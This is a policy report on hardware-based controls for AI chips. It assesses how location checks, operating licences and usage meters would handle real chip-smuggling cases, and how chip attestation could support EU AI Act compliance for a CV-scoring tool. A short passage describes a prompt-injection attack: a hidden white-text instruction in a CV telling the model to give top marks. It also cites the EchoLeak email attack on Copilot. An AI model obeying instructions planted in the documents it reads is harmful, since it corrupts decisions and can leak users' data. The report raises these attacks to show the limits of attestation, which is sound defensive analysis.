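Epoch estimated the total in two ways. On the export side, it counted nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, then adjusted for possibly false allegations and undetected smuggling. On the Chinese side, it modelled the grey market much as CNAS had. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000, and Epoch blended the two distributions for its final estimate.

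The largest unknown is how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch assumed that investigators and journalists detect between 10% and 80% of it, which would put the true total at 1.25 to 10 times the detected amount. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch's list of alleged diversions. Prosecutors have proved only part of the Super Micro case and have not charged Megaspeed.

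BIS has limited means of finding these chips. A senior BIS official said in 2024 that the agency couldn't monitor every export or investigate every possible violation, so opening one investigation meant not opening another. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, up from the $191 million it received in 2025. That money would have to cover every kind of product BIS controls, and the servers in the Super Micro case alone cost more than five times the requested amount. Avellar and Grunewald expect BIS to remain short of resources even if Congress grants the full request.

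### Fake servers in a rented warehouse

In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged three people linked to the American server maker Super Micro with conspiring to divert servers to China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers and claimed it would use them itself. A logistics company then repacked servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went there within a few weeks in spring 2025.

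Super Micro audited the buyer that August. By then, prosecutors say, the defendants had filled a rented warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas. Before a later Commerce Department inspection, one defendant and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number labels onto the replicas while surveillance cameras filmed them.

That defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea doesn't prove the case against the other two defendants. The Straits Times' *US probes if Alice Huang helped smuggle Super Micro products* reports that Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which says it is cooperating.

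A non-working replica can't sign a challenge, so the deception would have failed immediately if the inspectors had picked ten servers, switched them on and asked each chip for an attestation. A remote location check could have exposed it without a visit, but only if BIS treated a missing reply as a warning. The servers were supposedly in storage, where real chips couldn't have replied either. BIS could solve this by requiring each chip to come online within, say, 60 days of delivery. For servers that left in late April or mid-May, BIS would have had a warning by mid-July, before Super Micro's own audit and about five months before the Commerce inspection in December.

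An operating licence would have made the diverted chips useless once it expired, unless someone renewed it. But one of the accused sat on Super Micro's board, and prosecutors say the defendants used false documents to get the orders approved inside the company. If Super Micro had handled renewals, the same people might have approved those too. Nvidia or BIS would be a safer choice, especially if each renewal required a recent location check. A usage meter would have added little, because it provides no information about a chip's work if the chip never sends reports.

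### Chips diverted before installation

Alan Hao Hsu, a businessman from the Houston area, pleaded guilty in 2025 to smuggling Nvidia chips. Hsu and his company had bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of H100s and H200s from a supplier in North Carolina, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. Hsu acknowledged in writing that the chips couldn't leave the country without a licence, then exported some with false shipping papers. Prosecutors estimate about $50 million worth reached China. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that investigators traced more than $50 million of Hsu's funding to people and companies with links to China.

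Prosecutors also accuse Fanyue Gong of hiring workers at a New Jersey warehouse to replace Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand, "SANDKYAN". An undercover agent watched the work, and federal agents seized more than $30 million in equipment the next day. In Florida, prosecutors allege that two men used a fake property company to ship 400 older A100 chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia, according to Fortune (2026).

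A location check can't track a chip in a crate. It would give its first warning when the chip went online in China or missed its deadline to check in from elsewhere. A licence would work better here if chips left the factory switched off, as in Petrie's off-switch design, because a thief couldn't use them without a first licence. Hsu, who bought the chips openly, might have obtained that first licence easily, but renewing it would have been harder if renewal required proof that the chips were still in the United States.

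Hsu's case also shows a gap in any rule that covers only exports. The chips were sold inside the United States, where the buyer needed no export licence, and the shipping papers hid what was being shipped. The Chip Security Act would require location checks for exported chips, but a smuggler who lies to customs would not ask the seller to set up a check. To close this gap, Nvidia would also have to include the location function in chips sold in the United States. That still would not help with A100s, which lack the confidential-computing features that Nvidia's location software uses.

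### Resale through intermediaries

In November 2026, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte confirmed that a rack of 72 Blackwell chips found in Shanghai was one it had sold to a customer in Malaysia. It had delivered the rack as a sample in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte says it had the required permits and the buyer's signed promise not to resell to forbidden destinations. It has asked the customer for an explanation.

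About a year after delivery, Gigabyte traced the rack by its serial numbers, which identified the first buyer but not whoever sent it to China. A location check could have triggered an alert soon after the rack stopped responding from Malaysia. Somebody would still have had to act on the alert, and Malaysia's government admits it has no specific law against physically re-exporting chips. BIS can fine a foreign reseller, but prosecutors need an extradition to put one on trial.

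Smaller shipments are harder to investigate one by one. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Inspectors who examine a few hundred chips a year would probably miss most such shipments, but an automatic location check could test every connected chip.

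Operating licences would reduce the resale value of smuggled chips. Selling these chips is legal within China, and Epoch suggests that they can fetch 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*, Jacobs reports that Nvidia says diverted servers don't receive official support or software updates. The resale prices suggest that buyers are willing to go without support, but they would pay much less for a chip that was likely to stop working within a month.

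### The allegations about Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company founded in 2023, became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Nvidia formally approved it within four days of its creation, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025. Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch treats the difference of 50,000 as possible diversion, but its model includes the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none.

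The gap doesn't prove that anyone smuggled chips, since some could have been in storage or awaiting installation. Nvidia said in December 2025 that its internal review had found no evidence of diversion, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and inspected Megaspeed with Singapore police in June 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation.

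The US announcement in November 2026 included no charges against Megaspeed or its former chief executive, Alice Huang, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Singapore police found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but warned her for giving inaccurate information that played down her role. The police are still investigating the company and six other people. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

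A location check could settle this kind of dispute. If 50,000 of the 136,000 chips had left Megaspeed's sites, the chance that ten chosen at random would all still be there is about 1% (0.63^10). If the missing chips were in Megaspeed's own buildings, the company could have switched them on and disproved the accusation.

If the chips had needed an operating licence, the regulator would have faced a harder decision. After two years of investigation, US officials had still not announced charges. The regulator would have had to either leave the chips running or shut down a company that no court had convicted, which would also have stopped the work of its lawful customers.

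### Chips in Malaysia, users in China

Even if every Megaspeed chip had stayed in Southeast Asia, Chinese companies could have used them remotely. The New York Times reported that a Megaspeed subsidiary ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology company Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, owned by the Malaysian company YTL. Data travelled by fibre to Singapore and then through undersea cables to China, according to *New York Times Alleges Alibaba Used NVIDIA AI Chips*, a summary by the Malaysian technology site Lowyat.NET. YTL denies the allegations and says it provides space, power, cooling and connections, not computing services.

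Reuters reviewed internal records of about $13.3 billion in Megaspeed computing deals during 2024 and 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). Alibaba's Singapore unit appears often in the records, with agreements for computing capacity that run through 2028. Renting chips abroad in this way was generally lawful before the remote access rule of November 2026, although BIS now argues that some large arrangements already needed a licence. Epoch's smuggling estimate excludes rented chips.

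A location check would have found nothing wrong in Johor. If a chip there answered a landmark in Singapore within one millisecond, it would have to be within 100 km of Singapore, which is where the owner said it was. The check involves only the chip and the landmark, so the delay and the signature would be the same whether the user was in Kuala Lumpur or Shanghai.

BIS couldn't reliably identify the user by timing their connection either, because a user in China can connect through a computer in Singapore. A usage meter would count the same operations whoever the customer was. BIS could use an operating licence to punish a data centre that rented chips to a forbidden customer, but it would first have to find out who the customer was.

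### What customer checks and cloud audits would add

Basic customer checks might have stopped some of the smuggling cases before any chips changed hands. Hsu's company had been inactive for about ten years before it began using a vacant office to order millions of dollars' worth of chips. According to the Super Micro indictment, the Southeast Asian buyer could not store or use all the servers it ordered. BIS already tells exporters to treat an order that doesn't fit the buyer's needs as a red flag.

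Avellar and Grunewald propose stricter checks for high-risk sales. The exporter would collect the names of the buyer's owners, directors and major shareholders, along with the intended use and the address of the data centre. It would then compare these with US sanctions and export lists, using software that searches company records for hidden links. Such checks depend on complete records. They also take place before the sale, so they can't show what the buyer does a year later.

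Sellers also have a reason not to investigate their distributors closely. A chip designer or server maker is generally not liable for what happens after a distributor resells its products, unless it had "knowledge" that the distributor planned to divert them. BIS forbids companies from deliberately avoiding that knowledge, but deliberate avoidance is hard to prove. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that independent auditors review the checks. BIS would have to accredit those auditors, and no accreditation system exists yet.

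For rented chips, auditors could examine how much computing a cloud company supplies to each customer. The company would calculate:

total FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips

Suppose a customer rents 500 H100s for 180 days and uses them at 40% of their rated speed, for a total of about 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The chips have a combined TPP of about 7.9 million, below the 12 million at which the remote access rule applies. If the customer rents 500 from each of four unconnected companies, the total is about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but no company sees more than a quarter of the work. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that cloud companies share information about suspicious customers, as banks do to detect fraud.

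A chip's usage meter would be more useful in this kind of audit than on its own. An auditor could compare the chips' signed usage counts with the cloud company's bills. If the bills covered 500 busy chips but the meters showed 2,000, the company would have to explain who had used the other 1,500. The meters still wouldn't reveal whether a customer was a front for somebody else, so the auditor would need ownership records too.

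Malaysia's trade minister has asked Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers and share its customer checks. Sharing this information could help quickly because it requires no change to the chips.

### Sales that Washington allowed

Some of the chips in China arrived legally. Epoch reports that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the US restricted them in April 2025. Together they had about as much computing power as 220,000 H100s.

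CNAS estimated that the 50% cap in the January 2026 policy on H200s would permit about 900,000 H200-equivalents, according to *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so that allowance was over a third larger than Epoch's central estimate for all smuggling through 2025. Nvidia has since stopped these sales, but the figure shows how much a change in licensing policy can matter compared with better enforcement.

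A location check on an H200 licensed for sale to China would correctly show that the chip was there. It might also help BIS confirm that the chip had stayed with the approved buyer, if the buyer's site was far enough from other possible sites. An operating licence could in principle enforce the conditions of sale, though the Chinese government might help the chip's owner defeat the lock. No chip feature can address the objection that Washington should not have approved the sale.

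### Easier exports for more secure chips

The controls would have to reach a large share of new chips to make much difference. Several researchers want to reward companies for adding these controls. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes that BIS impose tighter limits on chips without security features than on chips with them.

Burga, a technology fellow at the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, designed the proposal around the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let companies in many countries each buy about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Burga wanted to cut the limit to 200 in places with a high risk of diversion, but keep the higher limit for chip models with a new "High Security" certificate. To qualify, a chip would need a way to verify its location or to become much less useful for forbidden purposes. It would also have to resist tampering, or at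 least show signs of having been tampered with. Exporters would have to report successful attacks, and BIS could withdraw the certificate.

The lower limit would do little by itself. A smuggler who wanted 17,000 H100s would need 85 companies instead of 10. Burga notes that a shell company can cost as little as a few thousand dollars to set up. At $5,000 each, 85 companies would cost $425,000, while the chips would cost $425 million at Burga's price of $25,000 each. The extra companies would give investigators more records to follow, but most of the benefit would have to come from the chips' security features.

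The exception that Burga wanted to amend disappeared with the AI Diffusion Rule, but BIS could offer the same bargain under the licences it now requires for Malaysia and four other countries. For example, it could approve certified chips faster or exempt small orders of them.

RAND's proposed exemption for chips with secure operating licences would relax existing controls, while Burga would add new ones. If attackers broke the on-chip features, RAND's exemption could leave more usable chips in the wrong hands than before, whereas Burga's proposal would leave BIS with roughly its original limits. Burga would also exclude China and Russia from the arrangement, because their governments have the means to defeat the on-chip controls.

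### Who would accept the bargain?

Chip sellers have a stronger reason to accept a security feature that reports location now than in early 2026. After the November rule, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. A feature that reopened those markets could quickly pay for itself. But the incentive disappears if companies expect the US government to loosen the rules anyway. They may also worry that location data will give them the "knowledge" that makes them liable, so any deal might need to protect sellers who report suspicious readings promptly.

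Honest buyers would get faster deliveries, but they would face more checks and the risk that an error might stop their chips. Smugglers would look for older or uncertified chips instead, and would have money to spend on defeating the controls. If an H100 costs $25,000 and sells in China for 1.5 to 2 times as much, the gross margin is $12,500 to $25,000 per chip. Smuggling would become unprofitable only if removing the control cost more than that per chip.

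BIS would gain evidence that it can't collect today, but it would have to judge whether the features worked. Burga describes the agency as "chronically underfunded and understaffed" and would make chip companies prove their claims, with technical help from the Defense Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. BIS has made a similar bargain before. In 2016, it exempted some sensitive data from export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a high standard, and the large US cloud companies now advertise services that comply. But encryption was already a mature technology, while most of the proposed chip controls still need research.

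The government's own interests further complicate enforcement. In January 2026, alongside the new H200 policy, the White House imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow set of advanced chips, according to LexBlog. H200s bound for China must first pass through a US laboratory, so the government could earn money from sales that BIS is supposed to police. The New York Times has also reported allegations that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tried to weaken the restrictions on chip sales to China, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. Chip-level controls would not fix this problem, because BIS's leaders could still choose not to act on a failed location check.

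The table assumes that the chips carry each control and that nobody has broken it.

| Failure | Location check | Operating licence | Usage meter | Customer checks and cloud audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy servers replace shipped ones | Detects, if chips must come online by a deadline | Prevents lasting use, if insiders can't renew it | Misses | May prevent, if the buyer clearly can't use so many servers |
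| Diversion before installation | Misses in transit; detects afterwards | Prevents use, if chips ship switched off and renewal requires a location check | Misses | May prevent, by exposing a front company |
| Resale through intermediaries | Detects | Prevents lasting use, once the issuer refuses renewal | Misses | May prevent the first sale; misses later ones |
| Unexplained gap in a buyer's stock, as alleged at Megaspeed | Detects missing chips, or clears the buyer | Prevents use only if the regulator acts on suspicion | Misses | May detect, through stock and billing records |
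| Remote use by a Chinese company | Misses | Misses, unless an audit first identifies the user | Misses the user; helps auditors check bills | Detects, if the ownership records are accurate |
| Sales that Washington allowed | Misses | Misses the sale; may enforce its conditions | Misses | Misses the sale; may detect unauthorised users |

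## Can hardware evidence help show that a high-risk AI system complies?

Evidence from the chip can settle only some of the points in a conformity assessment, because the AI Act's high-risk rules depend on what a system does to people rather than, as in US export controls, on where a chip is and who uses it. For example, a tool that ranks job applicants can run on lawfully bought chips in a known data centre and still reject people unfairly.

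Suppose a small software company wants to sell employers a tool that scores CVs. It takes an open model with one billion parameters and trains it further on one billion tokens (word fragments) from past job applications. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, so the company needs about 6 × 10^9 × 10^9 = 6 × 10^18 FLOP. One H100 running at 40% of its rated speed could finish in a little over four hours. The company then rents a server from a cloud provider to run the tool.

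### Why the CV tool is high-risk

If the open model's developer trained it on two trillion tokens, the training took about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1/800 of the 10^25 FLOP at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. The CV tool is still high-risk because Annex III, in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, lists systems meant to "analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates".

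The provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation determine the tool's intended purpose. If the company sold the same model as a general program for sorting text, and an employer then adapted it for recruitment, the employer would become the provider and take on the provider's duties. An attestation could confirm which model was running, but not the purpose its seller intended.

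The exemption for narrow tasks might cover a tool that only converts CVs to a common format, but its provider must document the reasoning before selling it. The scoring tool would not qualify, because automatically evaluating individuals is profiling. Other cases are less clear. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, and Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) describes a draft published by June.

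An AI system can also be high-risk if it is a product, or a product's safety component, and the product needs an outside assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I, which cover products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The Digital Omnibus narrowed the meaning of "safety component", so AI that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts unless its failure would endanger someone. According to Orrick, the Omnibus also moved machinery to the part of Annex I where fewer of the AI Act's duties apply directly.

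### Internal control or an outside assessor

The CV tool's provider would assess the tool itself, through a procedure called internal control. It would check that:

1. its quality management system meets Article 17;
2. its technical documentation shows that the tool meets the Act's requirements, most of which are in Articles 9 to 15;
3. its design process and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale match that documentation.

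The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking, the EU's sign that a product meets its rules. No outsider has to see the file first, but the provider must keep it for ten years and show it to national authorities if they give reasons for asking.

The alternative to internal control is review by a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has accredited and designated. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance or infer their emotions, may need this review. Their provider can choose internal control if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards, but must otherwise go to a notified body. If the system is for the police or for immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act at national level, acts as the notified body.

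A notified body can see much more than a buyer. It examines the quality management system and the technical file and, where necessary, has full access to the training and test data. It can demand more tests or run its own. It can inspect the trained model and its parameters only if every other reasonable way of checking has failed. Its certificate for an Annex III system lasts up to four years, with periodic audits during that time.

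AI in regulated products goes through the procedure that already applies to the product, with the AI requirements added. Notified bodies that assess these products must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the product rules take effect.

The Commission can extend outside assessment to recruitment and the other Annex III areas without a new law. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

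### Late standards and fixed dates

The Act's requirements are broad. For example, training data must be "sufficiently representative", but the Act doesn't specify how a provider of recruitment software should measure that. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. European standards organisations write them at the Commission's request, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. A provider that follows a standard the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. A provider can also comply without the standard, but then has to explain its own solution in the technical file.

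The Commission asked two of these organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for the high-risk standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, they missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a second one that August. To save time, they agreed to let some drafts skip the final formal vote if the earlier consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. Comments from the consultation would have to wait for the next version, so a first edition could contain problems that reviewers had already pointed out.

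The first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that it gives a presumption of conformity only with Article 17. Following it would help the CV tool's provider organise its checks, but would not establish that the tool meets Articles 9 to 15.

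The other standards were still in development in October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) lists risk management, cybersecurity and logging among their subjects. In November the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are made, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). If the standards aren't completed, the Commission can write "common specifications" with the same legal effect.

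Until there are standards or common specifications to apply, a company selling emotion-recognition software can't choose internal control. The CV tool's provider can already do so, but has less guidance on what would be good enough.

The Commission originally proposed that the high-risk rules should start only after it had confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were ready. The rules would have applied to Annex III systems six months after that confirmation, or on 2 December 2027 at the latest, and to regulated products after 12 months, or on 2 August 2028 at the latest. According to Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted the dates to depend on the standards, while the technology association CCIA Europe preferred fixed dates. The consumer organisation BEUC was concerned about the delay itself.

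Parliament and the Council instead made those two deadlines the fixed starting dates, so the rules will apply to stand-alone systems such as the CV tool from December 2027. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says companies shouldn't plan on another extension if the standards are late again.

Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. If the company began selling its CV tool to private employers in November 2027, it could avoid the high-risk duties as long as the design did not change significantly. A dated attestation of the model and software could help it show later that they had not changed. If the files had changed, the attestation would show this, but a person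 would have to judge whether the change was significant.

### Where hardware enters the file

Most of the hardware details belong in the technical documentation that Annex IV describes. The list on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page includes how the system interacts with outside hardware and which firmware versions it needs. Other articles of the Act cover logs, instructions, security measures and contracts with suppliers.

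| Provision | What it covers | Possible entry for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Annex IV, point 1 | The hardware the system should run on, outside hardware and software it works with, relevant software and firmware versions, and the form in which the provider sells it | A rented H100 server, a link to the employer's recruitment database, the driver and firmware versions, and sale as an online service |
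| Annex IV, point 2 | Computing resources used to develop, train, test and validate the system; cybersecurity measures | About four H100-hours for the final training run, plus earlier trials and tests; who holds the encryption keys |
| Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Automatic event logs, which providers and deployers must keep for at least six months if they control them | The time, model version, score and recruiter's decision for each CV |
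| Article 13 | Hardware needs, expected lifetime and maintenance, as part of the instructions | The minimum chip memory and the update schedule |
| Article 15 | Resilience to faults and to outsiders' attacks | A backup server and protection for the model file |
| Article 25 | A written agreement with suppliers on information, technical access and other help | The cloud company's promise to provide attestations |
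| Article 42 | A presumption that the system meets Article 15's cybersecurity duty if it has a recognised EU certificate | None, unless the provider obtains a certificate |

If the AI is part of a physical product, the file must also include photographs or drawings of the product's markings and internal layout. Article 42 offers a second way to meet the cybersecurity duty, through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's product-security law.

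None of these provisions requires evidence from a chip. The provider can describe its computing resources in hours or FLOP and support the figure with a cloud bill. A signed usage meter would make the figure harder to falsify, but knowing whether training took four hours or eight would not help an applicant much. Meters might be more useful for energy reporting, because the Commission must request standards for documenting how AI systems use energy and other resources, and chips can already record their power draw.

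Article 25 may be the provider's best way to get hardware evidence. The provider doesn't own the server, so it can't install its own security chip or inspect the building. But Article 25 requires a written agreement with suppliers of services as well as components, and this requirement probably covers cloud contracts. The provider could use the contract to require regular attestations, notice before firmware updates, and help with officials' questions.

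### What an attestation could prove

To use attestation, the provider would list the expected fingerprints of the firmware, program and model file in its technical documentation. The rented server would measure each of these as it loaded inside a trusted execution environment and sign the results. The provider, an employer or a market surveillance authority could then compare the signed results with the documentation. Training needed only one H100, so the provider could have attested the training run too, without the difficulties of attesting a run on thousands of chips.

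| Article | The provider's duty | What an attestation could prove | What it could not prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and test the system | The version in use is the version the provider tested | That the provider found the important risks, or that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| 10, data | Use relevant and representative data, and look for bias | Training used the data files listed in the documentation | That the data suited the job or led to fair scores |
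| 11, documentation | Keep an up-to-date technical file | The hardware, firmware and model in use match the file | That the rest of the file is complete and true |
| 12, logs | Make the system record relevant events automatically | The approved logging program ran, and nobody altered its records | That it recorded the right events, or that every CV went through it |
| 13, information | Give employers clear instructions, including accuracy and limits | The model is the version that the instructions describe | That the instructions are clear or the stated accuracy is right |
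| 14, human oversight | Let people understand, override and stop the system | The software that was running had an override function | That recruiters knew when to use it and did so |
| 15, accuracy and security | Achieve suitable accuracy, and resist faults and attacks | Genuine hardware ran unaltered firmware and software | That the scores are accurate, or that the model can't be misled |

#### Fairness and data

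Suppose past recruiters favoured men, and the model learned to do the same. It now shortlists 30% of male applicants but only 20% of equally qualified women. The server still produces a valid attestation every morning because it loads the same approved file, so someone has to compare the results for men and women to find the problem.

Hardware could make some of these tests safer. To check for ethnic bias, a provider may need data on applicants' ethnicity, which EU law protects as especially sensitive. The amended Act allows providers to use such data to detect bias if this is strictly necessary and they apply safeguards. According to Orrick, the safeguards include pseudonymisation, access controls, limits on sharing and prompt deletion. A trusted execution environment could hide the data from the cloud company during the test, and an attestation could help prove that only the approved test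 program handled it. The provider would still have to choose a good test and act on the results.

#### Logs and human oversight

Protecting logs is among the most promising uses of hardware evidence. If the server signs each entry and links it to the one before, a later change or deletion becomes visible. An investigator looking into a rejected job application could find out which version of the model scored it and whether a recruiter changed the result.

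Signed logs can't show what happened outside the system. The employer might have sent some CVs to a second server that kept no records. If the employer received 12,000 applications and the log had entries for only 11,400, an investigator would need to ask what happened to the other 600. This comparison works only if the application count comes from a separate source, such as the employer's recruitment website.

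Intact logs are better evidence of poor human oversight than of good oversight. If a recruiter approved 300 rejections in five minutes, at one per second, the log would be strong evidence that nobody had read the CVs. But if the recruiter spent a minute on each, you couldn't tell from the log whether they had exercised judgement or simply accepted the system's score.

#### Accuracy and security

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change how they work. Attestation can help when someone swaps the model file, installs altered firmware or disables a safety filter. It doesn't help if the attack comes through a document that the approved software is supposed to read.

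An applicant could hide an instruction in a CV, in white text on a white page, telling the model to give the highest score. The attestation would still be valid, because the server's hardware and software would be exactly as documented. Similar attacks have worked on commercial products. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a 2025 attack in which one malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak sensitive data without the user doing anything.

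An attacker who corrupts the training data before the provider records the model's fingerprint would also go undetected, because the corrupted model would be the approved one.

### Turning legal duties into technical checks

Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, tried to translate the Act's rules for high-risk systems into checks an assessor could carry out. They grouped the legal duties into 11 requirements, such as human oversight, risk management and record-keeping, and divided these into smaller parts. For each part, they looked for a suitable check in standards, audit manuals and scientific papers. They applied the result to a high-risk system from the car industry.

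Their mapping separates controls, which check an organisation's processes and safeguards, from tests, which measure how the system behaves. All seven checks for human oversight are controls. For example, an assessor would confirm that a person can take over at any time and that users receive clear information. Five of the seven checks for robustness are tests, including deliberate attacks and trials under extreme loads.

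Only one of these 14 checks, keeping an audit trail in tamper-evident logs, closely matches what attestation offers. Attestation could support some of the others by confirming that the assessor tested the same version that customers use, but it couldn't replace the tests. The mapping doesn't assume any particular technology, so the small role for hardware in these two areas seems to reflect the legal duties themselves.

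*Closing the Verification Gap in the EU AI Act*, a post on the Commission's Futurium discussion site, argues that authorities have no independent technical way to check what companies report about their compliance. It proposes four layers of software. The first inspects the system's outputs before users see them, the second applies rules derived from the law, and the third looks for patterns over time. The fourth keeps a permanent log and alerts the authorities to violations without revealing the underlying data. The post reports no test of the design and does not explain how an authority would know that a company had kept the software switched on, which attestation could help to show.

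### An experiment with signed records

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) proposes linking hardware attestation to a signed record of each action an AI system takes. For the CV tool, the record might show that an employer's account requested a score and that the tool gave the applicant 42 out of 100. A signature on the record proves that the tool's software produced it, but someone may have altered that software or replaced the model. Sokolov's method adds a signed measurement of the machine itself.

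The method computes a fingerprint of the recorded result and combines it with a new random number from the checker. A trusted platform module (TPM), a security component found in many computers, signs the combination together with its measurements of the software and model. The checker can then tell whether the result belongs with the measured software and model.

Sokolov tried four cases:

| Case | Result |
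|---|---|
| Approved model and a new random number | The checker accepted the machine's state |
| A different model measurement | The signature was valid, but the checker flagged the mismatch |
| An old attestation sent in reply to a new request | The checker rejected it as out of date |
| A forged result attached to a genuine attestation | The check failed |

The second case is the most relevant to compliance, because a provider could otherwise pass its assessment with one model and sell another. The experiment ran on only one computer, with a software imitation of a TPM and a made-up fingerprint in place of a real model file. The record was also artificial, and the checker performed only some of the steps a full system would need. The experiment shows that the parts can work together, but not that they would resist tampering by someone with access to a real server.

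An investigator also can't always use this method to reproduce a score. Many models choose their outputs partly at random, so the same CV might receive 42 one day and 47 the next. The provider could remove the random choice or record the settings behind it, but chips can still add numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. The attestation would still link the recorded score to the approved model, which may be enough if the dispute is about what the employer saw.

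#### No standard form for the evidence

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, has published a general design for remote attestation and, in 2025, a format for sending signed claims about a device. According to Sokolov, the formats for reporting a checker's verdict are still drafts. No standard yet specifies what attestation evidence for the AI Act should contain, so two providers could measure different parts of similar CV tools, and an authority would have trouble comparing the results.

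A standard would have to specify whether to measure only the model file or also the instructions and scoring rules around it. If the company stored a rule such as "reject anyone with a two-year career gap" in a separate settings file, it could edit that rule and change who got an interview without changing the model's fingerprint. The standard would also have to specify how often to attest, who keeps the list of approved fingerprints, and how long to keep the evidence.

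Forough and colleagues found a similar gap when they surveyed trusted execution environments for AI agents, systems that use other software to carry out tasks in several steps. They compared six hardware platforms, including the H100's. Some parts seemed mature enough for limited use, but no established framework protected an agent from end to end. A protected model might still exchange data with an unprotected database or outside tool. For the CV tool, that could be the program that extracts text from applicants' files. If that program dropped the second page of every CV, a valid attestation of the model would not reveal the mistake.

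The survey lists alignment with the AI Act as an open problem, but organisations are adopting the hardware for other reasons. Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 industry poll of more than 600 IT leaders, in which 18% said their organisations used confidential computing in production and 57% said they were testing it. A company that has already paid for this protection could produce compliance evidence at a lower extra cost.

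### How much would this change an assessment?

Hardware evidence would do little to reduce the work of first assessing the CV tool. The provider assesses the tool itself and already knows which model it built. It would still have to examine the data, test the scores, write the instructions and plan for human oversight. No article of the Act exempts it from any of these steps in return for an attestation. Even under Article 42, the cybersecurity certificate must cover the AI system, so a certificate for the chip alone would not be enough.

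For a small company, attestation could add to the work. According to Niestadt, the Commission first estimated that complying with the Act would cost a company at most €10,000, but later said that several of its cost estimates might be too low. A company with one CV tool probably wouldn't want to design an attestation system as well. A cloud company could spread the cost by offering the same evidence service to hundreds of customers. Small and medium-sized providers can use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and the Commission could add a standard place for attestation results to that form.

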